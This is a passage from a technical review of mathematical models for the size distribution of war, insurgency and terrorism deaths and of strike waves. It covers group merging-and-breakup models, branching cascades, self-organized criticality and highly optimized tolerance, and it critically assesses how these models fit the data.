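Each share now depends only on the shares for smaller groups. If breakups are very rare ($f$ close to 0), half of all fighters are alone. The equation then gives 1/8 of fighters in pairs, 1/16 in threes and 5/128 in fours.

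To find the pattern for large groups, put all the shares into one function, $G(y) = g_1y + g_2y^2 + g_3y^3 + \cdots$. In the square of $G$, the number in front of $y^k$ is exactly the sum on the right-hand side above, so the whole set of equations collapses into one:

$$(2-f)\,[G(y) - g_1y] = (1-f)\,G(y)^2$$

The shares add up to 1, so $G(1)=1$. Setting $y=1$ therefore gives $g_1 = 1/(2-f)$, which is where the half comes from. What remains is a quadratic equation for $G$. When $f$ is close to 0, its solution is

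$$G(y) = 1-\sqrt{1-y}$$

Expanding the square root in powers of $y$ gives the shares back one by one. For large $k$ they approach $g_k \approx k^{-3/2}/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, which is already within 4 percent at $k=10$. Dividing the fighters in groups of size $k$ by $k$ gives the number of groups:

$$n_k \approx \frac{N}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\,k^{-5/2}$$

So group sizes follow a power law with α = 5/2. The square root contributes 3/2 to the exponent, and counting groups instead of fighters adds 1.

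### The cutoff

With breakups included, the power law gains an exponential factor:

$$n_k \propto k^{-5/2}\,e^{-k/k_c}, \qquad k_c \approx \left(\frac{2-f}{f}\right)^2$$

For small $f$, the cutoff $k_c$ is about $4/f^2$, so doubling the breakup probability reduces $k_c$ to a quarter of its value. The table compares the number of groups with the number a pure power law would give.

| Breakup probability $f$ | Cutoff $k_c$ (fighters) | Groups of 100, relative to power law | Groups of 1,000 | Groups of 2,749 |
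|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39,600 | 99.7% | 98% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 1,520 | 94% | 52% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 360 | 76% | 6% | 0.05% |

The total number of fighters also limits group size. Johnson and colleagues simulated 10,000 fighters with $f$ = 0.01, so the cutoff from breakups was well beyond the size of the force. They attribute the bend at the end of their simulated curve to the finite number of fighters.

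Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, call the cutoff "a mathematical artifact only". In their model, any two groups merge at a fixed rate, so a larger pool of fighters has more mergers per breakup, which moves the cutoff to larger sizes. Their claim holds for a very large pool, but how large a real pool must be depends on merger and breakup rates that nobody has measured. They also suggest that breaking up cells may not reduce the severity of attacks in the long run, because breakups leave the exponent unchanged. But more frequent breakups would still lower the cutoff, and so reduce the chance of the very largest attacks.

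### From group size to deaths

The derivation produces a distribution of group sizes, but the data are death tolls. Johnson and colleagues connect the two partly by defining a group's "attack strength" as the average number of people killed or injured in an event that involves it. $N$ is the total strength of the force. A few people with explosives, or one bomber who knows when a canteen is full, can therefore count as a strong unit. Johnson and colleagues also assume that only one insurgent group takes part in each event, and that every group is equally likely to take part, whatever its size.

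The exponent for deaths depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose that deaths per attack grow as $k^\gamma$ and that the rate of attacks grows as $k^c$. Then

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{3/2 - c}{\gamma}$$

The model takes γ = 1 and $c$ = 0, which gives α = 2.5. If a group twice as large killed only one and a half times as many people per attack, α would be about 3.6. If it killed three times as many, α would be about 1.9. If groups attacked at a rate proportional to their size, α would be 1.5.

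That last possibility is a problem for the model. Johnson and colleagues assume that large groups break up more often because they meet the enemy more often, but also that a group's chance of being in a clash does not depend on its size. These assumptions cannot both be right if clashes produce many of the deaths.

The independent researcher Ingo Piepers made a similar objection within weeks in *Casualty Dynamics in Wars and Terrorism and the Scale-Free Organization* (2006). He argued that large groups attack less often because large operations are complex and risky, and that the size of an insurgent group is typically not correlated with the damage it does. For example, the ten hijackers who struck the World Trade Center killed 2,749 people. Defining size as deadliness would account for this example, but the rules for merging and breaking up would then make much less sense, because a unit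 with a strength of 2,749 would have to break up into 2,749 units that each kill one person.

If each fighter accounts for one death and breakups are rare, the model predicts that about 1 percent of deadly attacks cause ten or more deaths. The share in the RAND-MIPT terrorism data was 7.5 percent, so either an attacker typically accounts for several deaths or the model describes only the tail.

### The merging rule sets the exponent

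Clauset and Wiegel generalized the model to find out which assumptions matter. They let two cells of sizes $k$ and $\ell$ merge at a rate proportional to $(k\ell)^a$ and allowed almost any rule for breakups. For a large pool of fighters, the exponent is

$$\alpha = a + \frac{3}{2}$$

The model uses $a$ = 1 because $k \times \ell$ is the number of possible personal ties between members of the two cells. If the cells' leaders arranged every merger and size made no difference, $a$ would be 0 and α would be 1.5. The value of 5/2 therefore depends on an assumption about how fighters make contact, which is plausible but which no direct measurements support.

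Johnson and colleagues had earlier introduced a similar adjustment, a number δ that makes large groups less likely to merge or break up when it is positive. This gives α = 2.5 − δ. (*Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* has 2.5 + δ, which does not match the equation beside it.) They interpret a low exponent as a sign that large groups are robust and a high one as a sign that they are fragile. Clauset and Wiegel's result that the exponent doesn't depend on how groups break up undermines that interpretation. A low exponent means that large groups merge less readily. Groups leave a given size mainly by merging into larger ones, so slower merging lets more large groups accumulate.

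### Iraq, Colombia and the first nine insurgencies

In the 2006 study, the Iraq data covered 3,333 events from May 2003 to October 2005 and gave α = 2.31 above seven deaths. The largest event, with 965 deaths in Baghdad on 31 August 2005, was a crowd crush on a bridge after rumours of a suicide bomber, so the size of an armed group did not determine its death toll. Without this event and two sieges of Fallujah, each recorded as a single event, α is 2.42 above eight deaths. For Colombia, Johnson and colleagues used 20,227 events and counted injuries as well as deaths. They estimated α in moving time windows and found that it rose from about 1.8 towards 2.5 in Iraq and fell from about 3 towards 2.5 in Colombia.

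They attribute the low starting value in Iraq to the conventional war between armies. But by their own dating that phase lasted about six weeks, and their windows for Iraq were 400 days long, so nearly nine tenths of the first window covered the insurgency.

Their comparison with the log-normal was also uneven, because they fitted the power law only to events above the threshold but fitted the log-normal to all events. A log-normal fitted to the same tail might have fitted it as well as the power law did.

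Piepers pointed to a problem with the data from Afghanistan, where α was also close to 2.5. About half of the 1,430 events came from a list of 763 in which coalition forces killed Afghan civilians. If the exponent comes from how insurgents organize, deaths caused by a conventional army should have changed it. Johnson and colleagues could answer that a clash needs an insurgent group to be present, but that answer is less convincing for air strikes on civilians.

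These early fits were weak as predictions because an exponent of about 2.5 for terrorism outside the richest countries was already known, and the stated goal of the 2006 study was to explain it. Later data provide a better test. Bohorquez, Gourley and colleagues (2009), in *Common ecology quantifies human insurgency*, analysed 54,679 events in nine insurgencies and found exponents clustered around 2.5. They also introduced a fuller, two-sided model in which groups merge with others on their own side and fight those on the opposing side.

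### A test on 273 conflicts

*Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars* (Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel, 2018) reports the broadest test. It covers every conflict from 1989 to 2016 with at least 30 usable events in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's list, a total of 273 conflicts and 105,685 events. The mean and median exponents were both 2.5, and the middle 95 percent of estimates ran from 1.6 to 4.0. Exponents for 60 terrorist organizations, fitted separately, also clustered around 2.5.

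This is the best evidence for the model's central value, since most of these conflicts were not used to build the model. Small samples may account for much of the spread in the estimated exponents, though probably not all of it. Even if the true exponent were 2.5 everywhere, an estimate from 30 tail events would have a standard error of 0.27, and many of the fits must have used fewer events.

Spagat and colleagues then tested whether data from some conflicts could be used to predict event sizes in others. They fitted power laws to a random third of the conflicts and used the middle 95 percent of the exponents to predict a range for the ratio of events above one size to events above twice that size. They checked the prediction on the remaining conflicts and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The predictions did best when comparing events above 10 deaths with those above 20, and events above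 20 with those above 40, with median success rates above 80 percent. However, the typical predicted range was 1.4 to 8.6, which is wide enough to be easy to satisfy. Power laws did better than log-normals in a similar exercise, mainly because they gave narrower ranges with little or no loss of accuracy.

That exercise compared events above 10 deaths with events above 15. Predictions were weakest for the largest events, where the data are sparse and the choice of curve matters most. The test also involves no groups or mergers, so any mechanism that produced similar exponents across conflicts would have passed it. Several other mechanisms can produce exponents near 2.5.

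Spagat and colleagues conclude from these results that every modern conflict can generate very large events, even the 50 conflicts in their data in which no event had killed more than 20 people. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. They argue that the size of an organization does not limit its attacks, because strength also includes weapons and information. But in the original model the total strength $N$ does limit the average toll, and a weak organization would have a small $N$.

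### What an exponent can confirm

With adjustable merging, the model can produce any α from about 1.5 to 3.5. Suppose that without the model a conflict's exponent was equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.5 and 4. An estimate would then fall within the model's range 80 percent of the time by chance, so an estimate there could favour the model by at most 1.25 to 1. An estimate would fall between 2.4 and 2.6 by chance 8 percent of the time, so if a model predicted only that range, an estimate there would favour it by 12.5 to 1.

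The difference is just as large for extrapolation. Given 994 terrorist attacks that each killed more than ten people, the probability of at least one attack as large as 9/11 is 0.20 at the theoretical α of 2.5 and 0.32 at the fitted 2.4. It is less than 0.001 at α = 3.5 and nearly 1 at α = 1.5. The basic model gives a usable forecast, but the extended model allows almost any probability until someone measures how groups merge.

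Some studies use this flexibility to infer the fighters' organization from the exponent. In *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics*, Tkacova, Idler and colleagues (2023) divided 3,303 events in Colombia from 1989 to 2018 into seven regions and three periods. The exponent was 2.54 for the whole country but ranged from 1.79 to 5.34 across the separate regions and periods. The highest value is based on only nine tail events and has a standard error of about 1.4. Using the two-sided model, they interpreted a higher exponent as a sign that the sides were more unequal in strength.

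The exponent fell in five of the seven regions between the 1990s and the 2000s, which on this interpretation means that the sides became more equal in strength. Yet in the 2000s the government, with American support, set out to weaken the main rebel group, the FARC. The interpretation may still be right, because failed peace talks had left the FARC stronger at the start of the decade, but checking it requires a separate measure of each side's strength. The earlier study instead attributed high exponents in Colombia in the early 1990s to guerrillas staying in small units because they lacked communications or did not think larger groups were safer.

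*Physics reveals and explains patterns in conflict casualties* (2025) applies the theory to conflicts in the Israel–Palestine region. The predicted range of exponents there is narrower, from 2.0 to 2.5, and the estimates match it. After 7 October 2023, the exponent for Gaza and the West Bank shifted to 2.0, the heavy-tailed end of that range.

### The dispute over fit

In *Testing Richardson's Law*, Remco Zwetsloot (2018) challenged the claim that power laws are the rule within conflicts, after examining 700,000 events from 16 data sets and finding that power laws fit well only sometimes.

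Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, replied in part that many lists mix single events with composites, such as a month's count of bodies at a Baghdad morgue. Composites make up 36 percent of the Uppsala entries for the civil war in Angola, and removing them raises the p-value of the power-law fit from 0.14 to 0.81. They objected even more strongly to ACLED, another list of conflict events, because it recorded ten deaths when the true number was unknown, which created a large artificial spike at ten in its figures for Yemen from 2015 to 2019.

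They also replied that they had never claimed exact power laws, and that their model does not depend on a power law or an exponent of 2.5. The two-sided version can reproduce curves that bend at both ends. In it, the ratio of the sides' strengths mainly controls the slope, and the insurgents' total strength controls where large events become rarer.

The first reply is good because composites can make a sound model fail. The second makes the theory harder to refute. If the theory can fit a power law, a departure from one and a wide range of slopes, a good fit to death tolls is weak evidence for it. The theory would gain more support if researchers estimated the sides' strengths from other sources and correctly predicted the bend from those estimates.

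### Yemen and Syria

*Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, which Johnson wrote with Samar Moussa Abdou, bases its choice of a power law on the theory. It explicitly sets aside how well the power law fits and whether other curves fit better. It uses ACLED data from 2023 to 2025 and includes every event with at least one recorded death, so any artificial death counts of ten would stay in the data. Abdou and Johnson warn that the data are poor and that rounded death tolls are common, but they expect the exponent to remain reliable despite these problems.

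They divided each conflict into periods around major events and report exponents mostly between 2.5 and 3.5, which they read as a sign that fighters kept to small groups. In both countries the exponent fell towards 2.5 during heavy fighting in the spring and summer of 2025 and then rose again. They suggest that such a fall could give early warning of escalation.

Much of this pattern may come from the formula Abdou and Johnson used to estimate α, which is meant for continuous quantities. They used it because death tolls are typically much larger than 1, but several of their thresholds are only one or two deaths, where it is badly biased. If whole-number tolls follow an exact power law with α = 2.5, the formula gives about 3.3 with a threshold of two deaths and about 4.5 with a threshold of one. The last column below shows the exponent of a whole-number power law that would produce each reported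 value.

| Conflict and period | Threshold (deaths) | Tail events | Reported α | α for whole-number tolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen, January–February 2023 | 2 | 115 | 3.04 | 2.4 |
| Yemen, February 2023–January 2025 | 6 | 286 | 3.27 | 2.9 |
| Yemen, January–April 2025 | 2 | 421 | 2.93 | 2.3 |
| Yemen, April–July 2025 | 2 | 236 | 2.48 | 2.1 |
| Yemen, after mid-July 2025 | 1 | 223 | 3.50 | 2.2 |
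| Syria, September–November 2024 | 4 | 124 | 2.91 | 2.6 |
| Syria, November 2024–March 2025 | 11 | 118 | 2.89 | 2.7 |
| Syria, March–July 2025 | 13 | 112 | 2.59 | 2.5 |
| Syria, after mid-July 2025 | 5 | 130 | 3.50 | 3.0 |

After this correction, four of the five exponents for Yemen are below 2.5 and the sharp rise at the end almost disappears, but the rise in Syria remains. The correction assumes that the tolls follow a power law, which is doubtful. For the last period in Yemen, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the data and the fitted curve is 0.65, whereas with 223 events it would rarely exceed 0.08 if the curve were right. Part of this distance comes from the mistake corrected above, because a continuous curve cannot match whole numbers near such a low threshold. Testing the fit would have made the mistake easier to notice.

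Some of the deadliest events also had little to do with groups of fighters. In Yemen, these include a Saudi bombardment, an explosion at a petrol station and American air strikes on the Ras Isa terminal. Their death tolls depended on bombs, fuel and the number of people nearby.

### From attacks to whole wars

If attacks have an exponent near 2.5, the exponent of 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars needs a separate explanation. Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues tried to explain it by simulation. They created 1,000 artificial wars and gave each its own event exponent, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.5. They drew the number of events per war from a log-normal distribution, added up the deaths in each war and fitted power laws to samples of 100 wars. The resulting exponents were mostly between 1.5 and 1.7, as in the historical record. A later version, *Unifying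 casualty distributions within and across conflicts*, reports more detailed numerical evidence for this link between the event and war exponents.

Their explanation is that a few wars combine many events with an unusually large share of deadly ones. In the simulation, about 160 of the 1,000 wars would have an event exponent below 2, which makes the mean event size infinite, and about 23 would have one below 1.5. The heavy tail for whole wars depends on how much wars differ in their exponents and numbers of events, both of which are inputs taken from data. The simulation draws death tolls directly from power laws and doesn't model groups merging or breaking up, so its success doesn't show that real armed groups do so.

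Johnson Restrepo, Spagat and colleagues say in *A Computational Science Approach to Understanding Human Conflict* that they tried to derive the link mathematically but could not, and they leave it as an open problem. The simulation also replaces an explanation from 2006, when Johnson and colleagues attributed an exponent of 1.8 for whole wars to the large, robust units of conventional armies. That exponent described the total deaths in each war, although their model described single events.

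### Evidence about the groups themselves

Death tolls can test the model only indirectly, because the link between group size and deaths is itself an assumption. Clauset and Wiegel thought that a direct test would need data from inside terrorist organizations. They cite case studies of the global jihadist movement in which separate cells joined forces, sometimes for especially severe attacks. The cases do not show whether this happened often enough to produce a power law. The model also cannot apply directly to the worldwide record of terrorism, because cells do not merge across all organizations. Taliban fighters do not merge with the FARC, as Clauset and Wiegel point out. The worldwide record could still have an exponent of 2.5 if the records of most individual organizations did.

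The closest thing to direct observation of groups merging and breaking up comes from the internet. Spagat and colleagues cite a 2016 study of online communities of Islamic State supporters, which found that they merged and fragmented as the model requires. The 2025 work on Israel and Palestine also draws on day-by-day records of pro-Islamic State fighters joining and leaving online groups. Both are better evidence for this process than any death toll could be. But joining an online group takes far less effort and trust than joining an armed unit, and the groups that merge online are not necessarily the ones that carry out attacks.

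## Cascades that spread from one actor to the next

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914. By 4 August, Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war too. A cascade model treats a large event as a chain of small ones, each of which may set off others. It can therefore represent this kind of spread, which a model of year-to-year escalation cannot.

### The branching process

Francis Galton and Henry Watson developed the simplest cascade model in the nineteenth century to study why prominent families die out. In their model, one event triggers a random number of others, each of those triggers more in the same way, and the size of the cascade is the total number of events. Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, derive the model's properties with earthquakes in mind, treating each event as the slip of one patch of a fault.

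Let $m$ be the average number of events that each event triggers directly. After $t$ rounds of triggering, the newest round contains $m^t$ events on average. If $m$ is below 1, the mean size of a cascade is therefore

$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

which is 10 events for $m$ = 0.9 and 100 for $m$ = 0.99. At $m$ = 1 the mean is infinite, although every cascade eventually stops. Above 1, some cascades never stop.

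The full distribution is easiest to find if each event has exactly two chances to trigger another, each with probability $m/2$. A cascade of $k$ events then has $2k$ chances, of which $k-1$ succeed and $k+1$ fail. Multiplying by the number of ways to arrange them gives

$$\Pr(\text{size}=k) = \frac{1}{k+1}\binom{2k}{k}\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)^{k-1}\left(1-\frac{m}{2}\right)^{k+1}$$

For large $k$ and $m$ close to 1, this is approximately

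$$\Pr(\text{size}=k) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,k^{-3/2}\,e^{-k/k_c}, \qquad k_c \approx \frac{1}{(1-m)^2}$$

At the critical point, $m = 1$, the cutoff $k_c$ is infinite and the sizes follow a power law with α = 3/2. Corral and Font-Clos report that other versions of the process give the same exponent. Just below the critical point, the power law holds only up to the cutoff.

| Average triggered, $m$ | Mean size | Cutoff $k_c$ | Chance of 100+ events | Chance of 1,000+ | Chance of 10,000+ |
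|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 1 in 82 | 1 in 12 million | Practically zero |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 51 | 1 in 980 |
| 1 | Infinite | None | 1 in 9 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 89 |

In a record of 100 cascades, about two would reach 1,000 events if $m$ were 0.99 and about four if it were 1. Chance could easily hide that difference, yet a cascade is eleven times as likely to reach 10,000 events when $m$ is 1 as when it is 0.99.

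An exponent of 3/2 is close to the 1.53 that Clauset found for interstate wars. But to produce Richardson's law this way, $m$ has to be very close to 1. If each step in a war kills 100 people, the Second World War was a cascade of about 166,000 steps. With only about 200 states in the world, most of these steps would have to be battles or skirmishes rather than countries joining in. For the cutoff to lie at or beyond 166,000 steps, $m$ must be within 0.0025 of 1. If $m$ were 1.01, about 4 percent of wars would never end. Corral and Font-Clos make the same point about earthquakes, and it raises the question of why any real system would be so near the critical point.

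### Systems that tune themselves

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed that some systems move to the critical point on their own and stay there, which they called self-organized criticality. Their example was a simulated pile of sand on a grid. Grains fall one at a time on random cells. When a cell holds four grains, it topples and sends one to each of its four neighbours, which may topple in turn. Grains that cross the edge are lost.

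While the pile is low, few cells are close to toppling, so $m$ is well below 1 and sand accumulates. As more cells fill, avalanches grow longer. If the pile is overloaded, large avalanches carry sand over the edge and bring $m$ back down. In the long run, as much sand must leave as arrives. A grain that lands in the middle can leave only if avalanches carry it all the way to the edge, so large avalanches are unavoidable. This feedback depends on sand arriving slowly enough for one avalanche to finish before the next begins.

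Real piles don't always behave like this. *Strikes as Forest Fires* (Biggs, 2005) cites experiments with rice piles in which the power law depended on the type of rice.

In the similar forest-fire model, trees grow one by one on the empty cells of a grid, and sparks occasionally land on the grid. If a spark hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and all others connected to it through neighbouring cells. Fires are small while the trees are scattered, but growth gradually joins the trees into large connected woods. In his 1999 review *Self-organized criticality*, the geologist Donald Turcotte writes that most researchers accept the sandpile as an example of the phenomenon but disagree about the forest-fire model.

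### Wars as forest fires

Turcotte and David Roberts applied the forest-fire model to wars in 1998. They used the political scientist Jack Levy's list of 119 wars since 1495, measured size as battle deaths per million people in Europe, and found α = 1.39 for the larger wars. Four data sets on real forest fires gave values of 1.3, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. In their account, an invasion or an assassination is the spark, and the war then spreads through a connected region of "metastable" countries, such as the Middle East or the former Yugoslavia.

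The exponents agree less closely than they seem to. Raising the minimum size a thousandfold makes fires 8 times rarer if α is 1.3 and 32 times rarer if it is 1.5. Turcotte also gives no way to tell which countries are metastable before a war spreads through them, so the account can't be used to predict how far a particular war could spread.

### Cederman's simulated states

Cederman agreed that the size of a war depends on how it spreads, but he thought there were too many differences between forests and states for the comparison to explain anything. His 2003 model puts about 200 states on a grid of 50 by 50 provinces. In each period they follow these rules:

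1. A state divides its resources among its borders, half of them evenly and half in proportion to each neighbour's power. Fighting on one border leaves less for the others.
2. If a neighbour attacks, the state fights back until one side wins or the battle ends in a draw.
3. A state can attack without provocation if it has roughly a three-to-one advantage on a border. It normally considers this with a probability of only 1 percent per period, but if a neighbouring state is at war, it goes on alert and considers it every period.
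4. The winner takes the province it was fighting for. A state that loses its capital collapses.
5. Capitals tax their provinces, but they collect less from distant ones, down to about 10 percent. Technological change steadily extends the distance over which a capital can collect taxes and project force.

In Cederman's model, wars spread because a conquest strengthens one state and weakens another, which can give a third the advantage it needs to attack. Cederman left out alliances to keep the model simple, even though research he cites found that a state is more likely to be drawn in by an ally at war than by a neighbour at war. He measured a war's size by adding up the damage from all connected fighting, and a lull of up to 20 periods did not end the war.

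In 15 runs of the model, the median exponent was 1.55, and the power law extended over about four orders of magnitude. From real wars, Cederman estimated exponents of 1.41 for interstate wars since 1820 and 1.57 for Levy's longer list.

Cederman then changed the rules to see what the result depended on. Without technological change, war sizes spanned only 1.4 orders of magnitude and the power law disappeared. It also disappeared if states near a war did not go on alert. In sandpile terms, technological change is the slow supply of sand, and the alert rule helps one collapse set off the next. We learn more from this kind of experiment, which is impossible with real wars, than from the match between exponents. The straightness of the line, his main test, is less informative because a straight line accounted for 94 percent of the variation even without technological change.

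The model is much weaker as evidence that states tune themselves to a critical point. Cederman found it difficult to calibrate, because the world had to "simmer" without "boiling over" into permanent war, and he conceded that it did not fully meet the requirement that the power law appear without tuning. The simulated world also never settles into a steady state. States can conquer but provinces can't secede, so the number of states fell from 205 to 35 in the run he describes in detail.

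The exponent also depends on quantities that nobody has measured. In a 2001 draft with somewhat different rules, Cederman let innovations reduce the advantage a state needed before it attacked. A 5 percent reduction gave α = 1.75 and a 15 percent reduction gave 1.41. Wars at least a thousand times larger would be about 180 times rarer with the first exponent and 17 times rarer with the second.

In the draft, the largest simulated wars were much rarer than the power law implied. Cederman attributed this cutoff to the short runs and the small grid, and it moved to larger wars on a larger grid. Adding purely defensive alliances prevented large wars. That experiment was preliminary, and alliances that also support attacks might have the opposite effect, so leaving alliances out could make the model's tail too heavy or too light.

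### Linked exponents in African conflicts

Cederman's test used only war sizes. *Emergent regularities and scaling in armed conflict data* (2019) compares several measurements of the same conflicts, using 42,738 ACLED reports of battles in Africa between 1997 and 2016. It groups two battles into one "conflict avalanche" if they are within 140 kilometres and 128 days of each other, or if a chain of other battles links them with each step inside those limits. One avalanche covered parts of Tunisia and Libya from February 2011 to December 2016, stretched over 1,364 kilometres and killed 8,569 people.

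The exponent was 1.65 for deaths and 2.44 for duration. Deaths rose as duration to the power 2.5, so a conflict that lasted twice as long typically killed between five and six times as many people. If that relationship were exact, the exponent for deaths would follow from the exponent for duration:

$$\alpha_{\text{deaths}} = 1 + \frac{\alpha_{\text{duration}}-1}{2.5} = 1 + \frac{1.44}{2.5} \approx 1.58$$

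This is within the uncertainty of the measured value, 1.65 ± 0.08. Similar relationships hold for the conflict's diameter, the number of places it reaches and the number of reports, though some hold only because the uncertainties are wide.

The equation would hold for any process in which duration follows a power law and deaths grow as a power of duration. It is good evidence that the dimensions of a conflict are closely connected, but it doesn't require a critical point. The same is true of the study's finding that short and long conflicts follow nearly the same curve when the deaths in each are plotted against the share of its duration that has passed. About half the deaths occur in the first half. The study suggests using such curves to extrapolate from the beginning of a conflict to its end, but a forecaster would first need to know how long the conflict will last.

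*A scaling theory of armed conflict avalanches* (Lee, Daniels and colleagues, 2020) presents a model to explain these patterns. In the model, conflict spreads from a central place along a branching network that resembles roads, reaching one new place at each step. Deaths continue in each place at a slowing rate, and places reached later have fewer deaths. Some conflicts are also more intense than others throughout, and this intensity follows a power law.

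The model adds new places at a constant rate, so it is not a branching process, despite the word "branching" in its name. It has no $m$ that must be close to 1, which makes it an example of how spreading conflict could produce a power law without criticality. It gives an exponent of 1.58 for deaths, but Lee and colleagues estimated the growth rates from the same conflicts and assumed the heavy-tailed intensities that help to produce heavy-tailed death tolls. The model also predicts that the number of places grows in proportion to a conflict's duration, but in the data it grows as duration to the power 1.5, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.8.

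The longest conflicts depart from the common pattern because they stop spreading when they reach coasts or national borders. An analyst who extrapolated from the spread of smaller conflicts would miss this limit.

### Strike waves in Chicago and Paris

Biggs tested the forest-fire comparison on strikes, for which officials kept unusually detailed records. He counted 341 strikes in Chicago from 1881 to 1886 and combined those that began on consecutive days into 163 waves. Most waves consisted of a single strike. The largest, in early May 1886, included 115 strikes and involved 68,807 workers at 714 firms.

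In Chicago, α was 1.92 for strikes and 1.75 for waves, measured by the number of firms. A wave of any size therefore had a chance of about 0.59 of at least doubling. For strikes in Paris from 1890 to 1899, α was 1.62. Given the reported uncertainty of 0.08, the Paris value is consistent with a branching process at its critical point, but the value for Chicago's strikes is not.

Biggs describes two ways one group's strike can lead others to join. Within a workplace or trade, each additional striker makes success more likely, punishment less likely and strike-breaking harder to justify. Workers elsewhere may take a strike as a sign that conditions are good for striking, even if they have no stake in its outcome. A strike's size may also affect its spread, since strikes at two to four firms were rarer than the power law predicts, while those that reached five firms followed it more closely.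 If strikes spread more easily once they pass some minimum size, $m$ varies with size, whereas the simple branching process assumes it is constant.

Biggs also finds evidence of triggering in the timing of strikes. A new strike was more than twice as likely to begin on a given day if another had begun the day before. Shared causes could produce some of this clustering. For example, a federation of unions had chosen 1 May 1886 as the start of the eight-hour working day, so many of the strikes in the largest wave began together by plan. Biggs argues in *Positive feedback in collective mobilization* that the causes historians have suggested for the 1886 wave do not explain its size. In his account, much of the cascade happened earlier that spring, as each group of workers that organized encouraged others to do the same.

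He presumes that the May 1886 wave was near the practical maximum for a city of Chicago's size. If so, the power law fits the largest event on record but would not hold much beyond it.

### Heavy tails by design

Large events can also be a side effect of protection against small ones. Jean Carlson and John Doyle introduced this idea in 1999 and called it highly optimized tolerance. A standard example is a forest whose owner builds roads to stop fires from spreading. Lightning strikes some parts of the forest much more often than others, and the owner can afford only a limited length of road.

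Suppose the owner wants to minimize the average area burned. Where sparks land at rate $p$ per unit of area and roads enclose plots of area $A$, the expected loss per unit of area is $pA$. Smaller plots need more road, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{A}$. The owner therefore chooses $A$ to minimize

$$pA + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{A}}$$

where λ reflects how scarce roads are. The solution is $A \propto p^{-2/3}$. A place where sparks are a thousand times rarer gets plots a hundred times larger, so most fires are small and a few are enormous. If the rate of sparks falls exponentially from one side of the forest to the other, fire sizes follow a power law with α = 2.5.

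The exponent depends on the pattern of sparks and the cost of protection. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) points out that other objectives and constraints can produce heavy tails that are not power laws. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle get their power law by assuming two other power laws. In the forest, road length is related to plot size by simple geometry, so that relationship is reasonable to assume. For wars or terrorist attacks, no one has an equivalent formula for how losses fall as spending on protection rises.

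Carlson and Doyle emphasize in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that such systems are robust to the hazards they were designed for but extremely sensitive to unexpected ones and to design flaws. If lightning begins to strike the side of the forest where it used to be rare, the same number of sparks will do far more damage. The idea applies naturally to engineered systems such as power grids, whose blackouts vary greatly in size. It fits terrorism better than interstate war, because a police force can concentrate its guards where attacks are most common, while nobody allocates protection for the world as a whole.

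### Advice about preventing large events

If a forest tunes itself to the critical point, putting out small fires leaves more trees standing and connected, so a later fire can grow larger. Looking for the spark that will start the larger fire is also of little use, since another spark could start it just as well. Letting small fires burn or permanently breaking the connections between trees helps prevent large fires.

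In the designed forest, doubling the total length of road cuts every plot to a quarter of its size and makes fires above any given size eight times rarer (with α = 2.5). An owner who especially fears huge fires should also move some roads to the side where sparks are rare, even though this increases the damage in an average year. Unusual sparks are also worth studying because the design protects least against them.

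The disagreement is mostly about whether the system undoes the effect of prevention. In an ordinary branching process, reducing $m$ from 1 to 0.99 makes cascades of 10,000 events eleven times rarer while hardly affecting those of 100. Under self-organized criticality, pressure builds until $m$ returns to 1 and the benefit disappears.

Turcotte argued that relations between countries, and so wars, stay in a self-organized critical state whatever people do to stabilize them. He noted that firefighting and changes in land use had not removed the power law from real forest fires. But fires of every size could become much rarer without changing the exponent, so the power law's persistence doesn't show that those efforts failed. In his 2001 draft, Cederman agreed that stronger defences, such as missile shields, might be futile if states were in a critical condition, but he thought states could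 leave that condition by building trust, as France and Germany did after 1945. Unlike continental plates, he wrote, states can change how they relate to one another fairly quickly.

### Signs of a critical point

Cederman also warned that a power law alone does not establish self-organized criticality. Randomly stopped growth and the model of African conflicts both produce power laws without a critical point. Measuring $m$ would give more direct evidence. In a branching process below the critical point, a cascade contains $1/(1-m)$ events on average and only the first starts on its own, so a share $m$ of all events are triggered by others. Distinguishing $m$ = 0.95 from $m$ = 0.99 requires finding out whether 5 percent or 1 percent of events began independently. The corresponding cutoffs are 400 and 10,000 events. Conflict records rarely show what triggered each clash, and any unnoticed shared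 cause makes the estimate of $m$ too high.

Another test is whether the cutoff grows with the size of the system, as it did on Cederman's larger grid. The strike data don't show this. Paris had more than twice as many people as Chicago, but its largest wave involved about 14,500 workers, roughly a fifth as many as Chicago's. A single wave from each city is very little evidence, and Parisians went on strike much less often than Chicagoans, so a proper test would need many cities with similar strike rates.

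Self-organized criticality also requires large events to use up what fueled them. After a large forest fire, the burned area can't support another until the trees grow back. The two deadliest wars in the Correlates of War data both began in Europe, the second only 21 years after the first ended. If wars spread like fires, their fuel must be able to recover within a generation, and Turcotte does not estimate how quickly it recovers.

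## Sizes inherited from populations or produced by mixing

A heavy tail can appear even when events do not grow, merge or trigger one another. If a storm destroys a tenth of any town it hits and town sizes are heavy-tailed, the damage will be heavy-tailed too. If some armed groups are far deadlier than others, a list of all their attacks can have a much heavier tail than any one group's attacks.

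### Inherited tails

Let $X$ be the size of the city, state or crowd struck. If $X$ follows a power law with exponent α and the damage is $D = cX^\delta$, then

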